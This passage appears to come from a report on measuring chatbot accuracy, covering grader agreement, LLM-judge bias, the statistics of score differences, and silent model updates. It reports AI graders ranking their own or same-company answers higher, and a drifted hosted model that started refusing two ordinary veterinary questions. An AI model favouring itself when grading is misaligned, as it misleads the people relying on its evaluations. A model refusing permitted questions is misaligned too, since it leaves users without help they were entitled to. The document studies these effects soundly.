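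The paper cites an earlier study of isotretinoin questions in which graders agreed even less. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more graders, was 0.045 in that study, barely better than chance.

### Different doctors, different results

Low agreement matters most when it changes the result. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions*, the breast cancer study, had four surgeons rate replies to 40 questions. The table shows the p-values for the difference in accuracy between the two chatbots in this study and the deep vein thrombosis study. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

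| Rater | Deep vein thrombosis (ChatGPT and Claude) | Breast cancer (ChatGPT and Gemini) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeon 1 | 0.384 | 0.519 |
| Surgeon 2 | 0.415 | <0.001 |
| Surgeon 3 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Surgeon 4 | | 0.032 |
| Average of all | 0.085 | <0.001 |

Three surgeons rated ChatGPT's and Claude's replies about deep vein thrombosis. Surgeon 3's ratings alone would have led the paper to report that ChatGPT was more accurate, but there was no significant difference in either of the other surgeons' ratings or in the average of all three. All three surgeons found ChatGPT easier to understand, so that result depends less on who graded the replies.

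In the breast cancer study, surgeon 1 saw no real difference in accuracy, while surgeon 2 saw a large one. ChatGPT also came out ahead on clarity in the averaged scores (p = 0.005), but only surgeon 2 found a significant difference. The study reports neither a kappa nor an ICC, so readers must infer from the individual results how much the surgeons disagreed.

### Three automated graders

Suzgun and colleagues got much closer agreement from language models. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each graded the 850 free-response replies in the BBC news test. All three gave the same verdict on 805 of them (Fleiss' kappa = 0.915). The chatbots ranked in the same order under every grader.

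The language models only had to decide whether a short reply matched a reference answer, while the surgeons scored whole replies from 1 to 5 without one, so this doesn't mean that the models are better graders. A similar panel agreed much less often when it had to sort the chatbots' errors by cause, which takes more judgment.

All three graders also came from companies whose chatbots were in the test. Their close agreement suggests that none of them strongly favored its own company's chatbot, but they could still share mistakes. For example, if the BBC gave one figure and an equally good source gave another, even careful graders would all reject a reply that used the second figure.

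### When graders share their mistakes

Close agreement among graders doesn't prove that their grade is right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that three human examiners gave a Thai bar exam essay 1, 7 and 8 points, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the essay left out the decisive legal provision. The models also identified the omission but rated the reasoning acceptable. Their scores were much closer together than the examiners' scores. The two groups' averages were similar, at 5.7 for the models and 5.3 for the examiners, but neither average establishes whether an essay without the decisive provision deserves to pass.

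*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how reliable a verdict is when models agree on it. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 percent of the time, whereas they would almost never have been wrong if the models had made their mistakes independently.

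The number of independent graders that a panel is worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent graders. The panel got 72.0 percent right, and its best member got 71.8 percent by itself. On another set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points.

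More accurate graders don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders, although they came from different companies.

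The graders had no reference answer in either experiment, and some of the sentence pairs were open to interpretation. Checking a date against a known date leaves less room for shared mistakes, so these results are more relevant to panels that judge long replies about news or medicine.

A shared mistake can also favor particular chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used strong models to estimate how accurate other models were. When a grader and a chatbot made the same mistake, the grader marked the chatbot's answer as correct. This raised the scores of weaker models and sometimes those of models from the grader's own company.

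### Checking the graders against people

Researchers can test an automated grader directly by having people grade a sample of the same replies. For short factual answers, agreement is mostly high. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found 98 percent agreement on questions with a single answer. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), people found one grading error in 200 replies. The grader had marked the wrong World Cup stadium as correct because it treated two South African stadiums as the same one.

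Longer or less standard answers are harder to grade. *VisualNeedle* (2026) checked 1,800 replies to questions about images, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) checked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The table shows each type of error as a share of all replies.

| Type of question | Agreement with people | Wrong replies passed | Right replies failed | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
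| Short factual questions | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | +0.5 points |
| Questions about images | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.2% | +3.2 points |
| Legal questions | 88.3% | 0.9% | 10.8% | −9.9 points |

Agreement was 96 percent on the image questions, but nearly all the errors went in the same direction and raised measured accuracy by 3.2 points. The legal grader instead lowered GPT-4o's measured accuracy by almost ten points, because it often failed answers that were correct but less specific than the official one.

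A grader that is equally strict with every chatbot can still rank them correctly. In *ListQA* (2026), whose questions require lists of facts, the automated grader agreed with people on 92.8 percent of the listed items and scored all three models checked slightly too low. The image test is more worrying, because human grading lowered the accuracy of five model runs but left a sixth unchanged.

Human graders don't agree perfectly either, which limits how well an automated grader can do. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) compared two human graders with an automated one on a random sample of about 100 answers. The automated grader agreed with each person about as often (92.9 and 90.6 percent of answers) as the two people agreed with each other (92.7 percent).

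The reference answers can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people recheck answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA that an earlier project had graded against reference lists. The checkers looked up the facts without seeing those lists. The study estimates that about 30 percent of the answers marked wrong were factually correct, and that about 4 percent of those marked correct were wrong.

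An automated grader with the same lists has these gaps too. One that only chose between correct and incorrect rejected about 20 percent of the correct answers and accepted about 3 percent of the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues then built a grader that also consults Wikipedia when a reply doesn't match the list. It rejected only about 8 percent of the correct answers, but it accepted 7 percent of the wrong ones and cost four times as much to run. They found that simple matching works better when the list is complete and up to date.

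### Favor for their own family

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one and without a reference answer.

A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. To allow for this, the researchers compared the place each model gave its own answer with the average place the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol put its own answers between first and second place, while the other models put them between fourth and fifth.

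Showing the models who had written each answer reduced the average bias only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a sample of the questions. The bias was also about the same with and without written criteria. The models were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning rather than to names. They showed a similar preference for answers from the same company, though the study's design can't fully separate this from a model's preference for its own answers.

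The study shows that changing the grader can change the ranking even when the answers stay the same. It can't show whether the other seven models ranked the answers correctly, because doctors hadn't finished reviewing them.

A reference answer seems to greatly reduce a model's bias toward its own replies when it grades. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models given one showed no significant preference for their own replies. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias can persist when graders have a detailed list of criteria, but that it was comparatively low on criteria that are easier to verify. So it probably matters little that GPT-4.1 graded its own replies on SimpleQA Verified. I would worry more about a medical or news test in which one company's model scores long replies for overall quality.

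### Length and confidence

In the study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote it. Longer answers may also be more complete, so this doesn't prove that the graders were rewarding padding.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from completeness by adding filler to some answers and cutting others short. Some graders, including Llama, preferred the padded versions. Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When the longer answer really was more complete, all the graders usually chose it. The length bias depends on the grader, so applying the same correction to every score would be a mistake.

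A confident tone might also mislead a grader. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for this with pairs of answers. In one pair, about what happens to hair and nails after death, one answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the other begins "It is an indisputable fact" and claims that they keep growing. Another pair adds a citation to a false claim about charging phones. A grader can ignore the tone and check the claim if it has a reference answer, but otherwise it has to rely on its own knowledge.

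*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much a reference answer helps a grader. The grader's score was the average of the share of correct answers it passed and the share of wrong answers it failed, so random guessing would score 0.5. The grader scored 0.645 with no reference answer or background information, and 0.919 with a reference answer. But when a question had many acceptable answers, a single reference answer led the grader to reject correct statements.

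### What improves grading

Written criteria help if they are specific. The breast cancer surgeons had a definition for each score, such as full consistency with current guidelines for a 5, and they still disagreed. Each surgeon had to decide what the guidelines required and how serious a mistake was. Graders have much less to decide when they are given an accepted range for a number or a list of known errors, like the one that exposed outdated advice in the dental x-ray study.

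Blinding keeps graders from favoring a chatbot by name, but they may still recognize its replies. Keles and colleagues gave all the replies the same font and formatting, mixed both chatbots' replies in each of two batches, and waited at least a week between batches so that the surgeons would forget earlier replies. The isotretinoin study also hid the names, but its researchers concede that dermatologists who knew the chatbots might have recognized them. Ansari and colleagues found that blinding does little to reduce self-preference in automated graders, so a grader from a company with no chatbot in the test is safer.

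Adding human raters makes their average score more reliable, but slowly. By the formula above, Keles and colleagues would have needed six surgeons for an ICC of 0.75 and 17 for an ICC of 0.9. Improving the grading criteria would probably take less effort than recruiting more surgeons.

Automated graders share mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues got more independent votes by mixing strong models with weaker open-weight ones, but the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another set of replies, the mixed panel did better than the three. Averaging repeated scores from the same grader only removes random variation, as Feng and colleagues point out. It can't fix an error the grader makes every time.

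When graders disagree, they can discuss the reply or ask a third person to decide, which researchers call adjudication. Feng and colleagues used a third person for 44 of 400 answers. In the LongMemEval study, the two graders discussed their differences without seeing the automated grade, so it couldn't influence them. The final grades don't show how much the graders originally disagreed, so researchers should report the kappa for the original grades.

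Evaluators who fix a grader need new replies to test it on. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), an early grader sometimes passed replies that began with "UNKNOWN" because the right answer appeared later in the text. An audit of 80 replies helped the researchers find the remaining bugs. Because they had designed the repairs around those 80, they tested the repaired grader on 120 other replies. People graded these without knowing which model had written them or what the grader had decided, and they agreed with the grader on 118.

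## Repeated questions and the size of chance differences

Even with a perfect grader, a chatbot's score would change a little if evaluators ran the same test again, because some replies would differ. It would also change if they wrote new questions on the same topics. Either kind of variation can put the weaker of two chatbots ahead, so evaluators need to know how large a gap chance could produce.

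### Why answers change

A chatbot can answer the same question differently a minute later because of random word choice and rounding differences on the server. If testers switch off the random choice, their score describes the model's most likely reply rather than the randomly drawn reply that an app user gets.

Search results change more slowly. A chatbot that finds nothing useful at first may find a good article later, as happened with some of the false claims that Full Fact asked about before and after publishing its fact checks.

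The wording also affects the answer, since a model computes its probabilities from the exact text of the question. "When was Mohammed Racim born?" and "Wasn't Racim born in 1898?" have the same correct answer, but the reply to the second is more likely to give the wrong date, 1898, because the question includes it.

An app may give the model information about the user, such as a location or notes from earlier conversations. Sometimes this should change the answer. For example, a pregnant woman in England may qualify for the Sure Start Maternity Grant, but one in Scotland can't. Evaluators who vary these details therefore have to check whether the reference answer still applies.

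| Source of variation | How testers can detect it |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice of words | Ask again in a new conversation |
| Server load | Ask again with the randomness switched off |
| Search results | Ask again on other days and save the cited pages |
| Wording | Ask for the same fact in several ways |
| Information about the user | Ask from accounts with different locations or histories |

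Asking a question ten times in a row shows the effect of random word choice and perhaps of server load, but almost nothing about the other three.

### Unstable answers and stable mistakes

Imagine two chatbots, X and Y, that both get 97 percent of questions right on a single try. X has a 97 percent chance of being right on each question. Y always gets the same 97 percent of questions right and the other 3 percent wrong.

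Someone who asks X each question three times and takes the majority answer will be right 99.7 percent of the time. Asking Y again doesn't help, because when it gets a question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer every time.

If evaluators rerun a test of 1,000 questions, X's score will typically move by about half a point. Y will get exactly 970 right again, which makes its score look extremely precise. But on a new set of 1,000 questions, Y's score would also typically move by about half a point, because the set would contain a different number of questions that Y gets wrong. A rerun doesn't show this because it measures only variation between runs, and all of Y's variation is between questions.

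Real chatbots are somewhere in between. They almost always get some facts right, almost always get others wrong, and waver on the rest.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Full Fact's daily benchmark measures how much chatbots' answers vary over time. The charity put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and published its first results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff annotated the replies to 22 questions by hand, some of them simple factual questions and others on contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

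Consistency is one of the annotators' five criteria. Full Fact counts a chatbot as consistent if it gives "materially the same answer" over time and when the question is reworded, so a chatbot can change its phrasing from day to day without losing marks.

Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. In one of them, a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

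Other problems were more common. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Several gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy because a chatbot could repeat any of these mistakes every day for ten weeks.

A chatbot can answer a question incorrectly on Sunday and correctly on Monday by chance, even if nothing changed overnight. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of answering correctly each day, independently of its answers on other days. The chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent. Ten weeks contain 69 pairs of consecutive days, so chance alone would produce about 11 such corrections on average.

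Testers would have to ask each question several times a day to find out whether the search results or the model had changed. If the replies varied as much within a day as between days, random word choice could explain the changes.

Full Fact's benchmark asks each chatbot the same 22 questions every day, which produces 1,540 replies per chatbot over ten weeks. That is plenty for studying how stable those answers are, but 22 questions are a small sample of what people ask. The benchmark is therefore better suited to finding unstable or outdated answers than to ranking chatbots that perform about equally well.

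### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) combined repeated questions with different versions of each question. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them.

The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original prompt and three close variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The models answered each prompt six times, without web search or code. Under the strict measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

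The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of prompts right on a single try. Under the strict measure, they passed 80.5 to 92.4 percent of families, with an average of 85.8 percent. The same models passed every family when one success in four attempts was enough.

The single-try score estimates how likely the next answer is to be right, which is what matters to someone who asks a chatbot an occasional question and can check the reply. The strict score estimates how many kinds of task a model can handle without a single failure, which matters more to a company that wants to run the same task thousands of times without supervision.

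The share of single answers a chatbot gets right does not determine the share of families it passes, which also depends on how its mistakes are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8 percent of single answers right. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have passed about 70 percent of families (0.978 to the sixteenth power), but it passed 92.4 percent. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a few families, so Astra is closer to chatbot Y than to chatbot X.

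Warnings about long automated tasks also depend on whether errors are independent. A model that is right 97 percent of the time at each step would fail about half of all 23-step tasks if its errors were independent. If the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of step, most tasks will fail less often than that, and a few will fail nearly every time.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers found the failure surprising. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail ordinary easy questions. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, so the scores are also a poor measure of how reliably the models recall facts.

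The selection of prompts may also affect the ranking. Two of the five models used to pick them came from Anthropic, two from Google and one from OpenAI, so the prompts probably lean somewhat toward ones that Claude and Gemini models find hard. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent of families. The selection could explain part of its 19-point gap to Astra, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8 percent on these prompts with a single attempt, lower than the best models' single-try scores. Finding out whether people are more consistent than the models would require giving them the 16-answer test.

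### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a chatbot's score on a test and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a share of correct answers p on n questions, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 55.3 percent of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified. The standard error of that score is √(0.553 × 0.447 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Researchers usually report a range of about two standard errors on either side of the score, which here is 52.2 to 58.4 percent.

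GPT-5 scored 50.9 percent on the same test, also with a standard error of 1.6 points. The gap between the two scores is 4.4 points. To get the standard error of the gap, evaluators square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root, which gives 2.2 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z, which is about 2.0 here. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because two equally accurate chatbots would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time.

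The table shows this calculation for three comparisons, assuming the chatbots' results are independent. The last column gives the probability that two equally accurate chatbots would differ by at least this much.

| Scores | Questions | Gap | Standard error of the gap | z | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.3%, GPT-5 50.9% | 1,000 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5% |
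| Two imagined chatbots, 80% and 65% | 20 | 15.0 | 13.9 | 1.1 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0% | 2,100 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 36% |

The largest gap, 15 points, is weak evidence because it comes from only three questions. Many of the medical studies use about as few. The BBC news test had over 100 times as many questions, but the gap between its top two models is so small that it could also easily be due to chance.

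The standard error covers only chance variation in which questions are in the test and how the replies turn out, not wrong reference answers, a biased grader or the choice of models used to filter the questions. On SimpleQA Verified, the filter alone could shift a comparison by three or four points. Adding more questions of the same kind would shrink the standard error but leave the bias from the filter unchanged.

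### Comparing chatbots question by question

The chatbots answer the same questions, and strong models tend to get the same ones right. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so the gap between them varies less than the calculation above implies. That calculation treats each chatbot as if it had answered its own random set of questions.

A paired test takes this into account. McNemar's test ignores every question that both chatbots got right or both got wrong. It looks only at the questions on which they differ. If the chatbots are equally accurate, each of these is like a coin toss, and each chatbot should win about half of them. For a reasonably large number of questions,

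z = (A − B) / √(A + B),

where A is the number of questions that only the first chatbot got right and B is the number that only the second got right.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44 more questions right than GPT-5. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the two models differ, as the table shows. The row with 499 differences is what we would expect if their successes were unrelated.

| Questions on which they differ | Only Gemini right | Only GPT-5 right | z |
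| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 499 | 271.5 | 227.5 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 172 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 122 | 78 | 3.1 |

Gemini's lead is borderline in the first case and fairly convincing in the last, even though the scores don't change. Readers can't do this calculation from the percentages alone, so it helps if researchers also publish the grade for each question.

Even with pairing, a very small test can detect only large differences. In the 20-question example, one chatbot got 16 right and the other 13. At best, the leader got everything right that the other did, plus three more. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so even then the difference isn't statistically significant. With 20 questions, a chatbot would have to lead by at least six, or 30 percentage points, for the difference to be significant.

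In the BBC test, Gemini 3 Flash made about 92 mistakes and Grok 4 about 105. Gemini's lead would be statistically significant only if both models got about 80 of the same questions wrong, which is unlikely because they used different search tools.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested five training methods meant to make models more factual. They applied each method to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and used paired tests to compare the result with the original on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions. None of the five resulting models was significantly more accurate than the original on either set, and two scored about 18 and 25 points lower on TruthfulQA.

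McNemar's test works only for replies that are either right or wrong. For long replies, which can be partly right, Amatya and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew prompts at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until they had a new test of the same size, and then recalculated the gap between the two models. They did this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how much the gap depends on the particular prompts.

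### Related questions

These formulas also assume that the questions are unrelated. SimpleQA broke this assumption by including 119 questions about Colombian municipalities. A model is likely to get most of them right or most of them wrong, so they contain much less information than 119 questions on different subjects.

If questions come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, the number of unrelated questions they are worth is approximately

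n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

This formula also applies to panels of graders who tend to make the same mistakes. CitizenQuery-UK has 22,066 questions from 2,781 government web pages, or about eight per page. If the correlation within a page is 0.3, the questions give about as much information as 7,100 unrelated ones, and the true standard error is almost 1.8 times what the simple formula gives.

Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each group as a unit. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Kelly and colleagues did this with a bootstrap that draws whole families instead of single prompts. With 136 families, the standard error for a model that passes 80 percent of them is about 3.4 points. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 percent, but in an unpaired comparison, that gap could be due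 to chance (z is about 1.3). Requiring 16 correct answers makes the exam stricter but leaves fewer units to compare.

The BBC test has the same problem on a smaller scale. The software wrote 25 questions a day from at most 15 articles per service, so some questions must share an article. If a chatbot's search misses that article, the chatbot may get every question based on it wrong.

### What repetition can reduce

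Suppose a chatbot always gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, always gets another 400 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200. Its expected score is 50 percent. The table shows how many percentage points its measured score would typically differ from its long-run average on the same questions, and from its score on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

| Test | Replies to grade | Same questions | All similar questions |
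| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 questions, asked once | 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 questions, asked ten times | 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 questions, asked once | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Asking each question ten times nearly eliminates the effect of luck in individual replies. It barely improves the estimate of a chatbot's accuracy on other questions, because most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from which questions are in the test. For the same number of replies, asking new questions improves the estimate far more.

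New questions take more work, though, because somebody has to write them and verify the answers, while a repeated question needs only another reply and grading. Repeating questions is also the only way to find out which answers are unstable. A reasonable compromise is to devote most of the resources to different questions and repeat a sample of them.

Repetition also can't correct for a wrong reference answer or a misleading phrase in the question.

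### False winners

The more chatbots a test compares, the more likely it is that some will differ significantly by chance. Six chatbots make 15 pairs, and the 13 models on SimpleQA Verified make 78. If all 13 were equally accurate, about four pairs would still differ significantly at the usual 5 percent level. If they also scored around 50 percent and made unrelated mistakes, chance alone would typically put the top model about five points ahead of the bottom one.

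Comparing several criteria has the same effect. A medical study that tests three chatbots on five criteria has 15 comparisons, and a single significant result among them could easily be luck.

Holm's correction, which Amatya and colleagues used, sets a stricter standard. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With 15 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05 / 15, the next below 0.05 / 14, and so on. The first p-value that misses its threshold and all larger ones count as not significant.

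The election results in ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) are a good example. These are the shares of replies that were accurate, specific and complete:

| Chatbot | Share |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% |
| Muse Spark | 61% |

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected 2,400 replies from six chatbots. If each chatbot gave 400 and the replies were independent, GPT-5.5 and Gemini are both clearly ahead of the other four, even after Holm's correction. Those eight of the 15 pairwise comparisons have tiny p-values. The next smallest p-value, about 0.04, is for GPT-5.5 against Gemini. With seven comparisons left, it would have to be below 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007, so the difference is not significant. The order of the bottom four could also be due to chance. The data therefore support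 two groups of chatbots rather than six ranks, although a paired test might separate GPT-5.5 from Gemini.

The correction is necessary if someone looked through all 15 pairs and picked out the most striking gap, but not if they decided before the test to compare just those two.

### How many questions are enough

Evaluators can work out the size of a test in advance. They choose the smallest gap they care about and how often they want to detect it. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference, with the chatbots' results treated as independent, they need about

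n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies and d is the gap between them. These are the numbers for a gap of five points:

| True accuracies | How the results are related | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 55% | Unrelated | 1,560 |
| 50% and 55% | Paired, differing on 30% of questions | 940 |
| 50% and 55% | Paired, differing on 20% of questions | 630 |
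| 90% and 95% | Unrelated | 430 |

A set of 1,000 questions is about right for detecting a five-point difference if the evaluators use a paired test, and somewhat small if they don't. With 750 questions and no pairing, they would miss a real five-point difference about half the time. A 20-question study that finds "no significant difference" provides almost no evidence that two chatbots are equally good.

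Related questions increase these numbers. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, evaluators need two and a half times as many.

The number of questions needed also rises with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many. To reliably detect the 0.6-point difference between Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, the BBC test would have needed about 19,500 questions without pairing. At 150 a day, that would have taken 130 days instead of 14, and the companies might well have replaced the models before the test ended.

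## How model updates date the results

A sound comparison can be out of date by the time someone reads it. ChatGPT changed several times in early 2026. On February 10, OpenAI revised GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. Three days later, it removed GPT-5, GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT. GPT-5.3 Instant then became the default for logged-in users, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI makes GPT-5.3 the new ChatGPT default*, but stayed off in business and university workspaces unless an administrator turned it on. GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it on May 5 (ChatAI, *OpenAI Replaces ChatGPT's Default Model With GPT-5.5 Instant*, 2026). Paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months. Free users did not have that option, according to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*.

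### What changes under one name

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls it product drift when a company puts a different model behind a name, and version drift when the model stays the same but the company changes how it runs. Both have many forms. These examples come from that study and from OpenAI's announcements, including OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*:

| What changed | Example |
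| --- | --- |
| The default model | GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT |
| The model, under the same model name | OpenAI revised GPT-5.2 Instant |
| Routing | Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| The safety filter | Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 with a new filter and the same trained network |
| Default settings | In October 2026, some paying ChatGPT users got GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium effort in a preset that had used GPT-6.1 Sol at Light |

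A new search tool can affect a chatbot's results as much as a new model. In the live news test by Zhang and colleagues, changing the search tool was enough to reverse a ranking, so a company could cause a reversal without changing the model.

Testers who use an API can usually request a dated version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Other names, called aliases, point to whatever version the company currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. If a study reports only "deepseek-chat", readers therefore need the test date to work out which model it tested.

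A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, for example, Anthropic has used names without dates for fixed versions. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine companies they studied offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which version each alias currently refers to. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of those seven discloses the exact version behind it.

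A model's behavior can change even when its version is fixed. According to Facchini, OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a hosted model that changed while its identifier stayed the same. One measured bias halved while a related one did not change, and the model began refusing two veterinary questions. In June it reasoned before answering in 59 percent of runs, but in a comparable setup later, it did so in every run.

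### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The first well-known study of such changes appeared in July 2023, when many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks, including deciding whether a number is prime.

In the original version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 got 97.6 percent of them right in March and 2.4 percent in June. This drop doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4 got worse at math, because a program that can't do any math would score 100 percent on such a test by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime."

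Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it wasn't. The article concluded that the model's habits had changed and that the study contained no evidence of a lost ability.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. These are the results on the combined set:

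| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, without that instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to think step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, without that instruction | 50.5% | 60.4% |

The March version of GPT-4 did more than guess "prime". If it still got 97.6 percent of the primes right, it must have got about 70 percent of the composites right to reach 84.0 percent overall. The apparent conflict with Normal Tech probably arises because GPT-4 could identify easy composites but not hard ones. Normal Tech used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. About 95 percent of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have such a factor, and many are obvious because they end in an even digit or a 5.

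Most of the drop in June came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction. In March it wrote out its steps, and its replies averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged 4 characters, about the length of "[No]". The gap between the two versions was 32.9 points with the instruction and 8.6 points without it. GPT-3.5 improved partly because its June version reasoned before answering. The March version tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the correct answer, "Yes", so the researchers had to mark it wrong.

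So the critics were right that the original test couldn't show a loss of ability. But people who kept using the same prompt did get worse answers, so the distinction makes little practical difference to them. Random variation can't explain the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the same version again, its answers changed at rates of only 2.8 and 7.0 percent. On a second math task, 67.6 percent of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June.

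On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 declined, the reverse of what happened on questions about prime numbers. The conclusion that GPT-4 got worse was therefore too broad.

### Studies that went back a year later

Facchini tested GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and repeated the test in September 2026 with character-for-character identical prompts. A third round five weeks later showed how much the results vary over a short period. Models had to decide whether to invest in a startup and how much, based on a pitch that stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. These questions have no correct answers, so the study measures bias instead of accuracy, but its design would suit a factual test.

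GPT-4.1 gave more money to founders from elite universities, by 0.47 standard deviations in 2025, 0.37 a year later and 0.38 five weeks after that. An advantage for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero. The nine measured effects changed significantly as a group (p = 0.005), but no single one did under the study's strictest test. This is fairly good evidence that something changed over the year, but it only weakly indicates exactly what.

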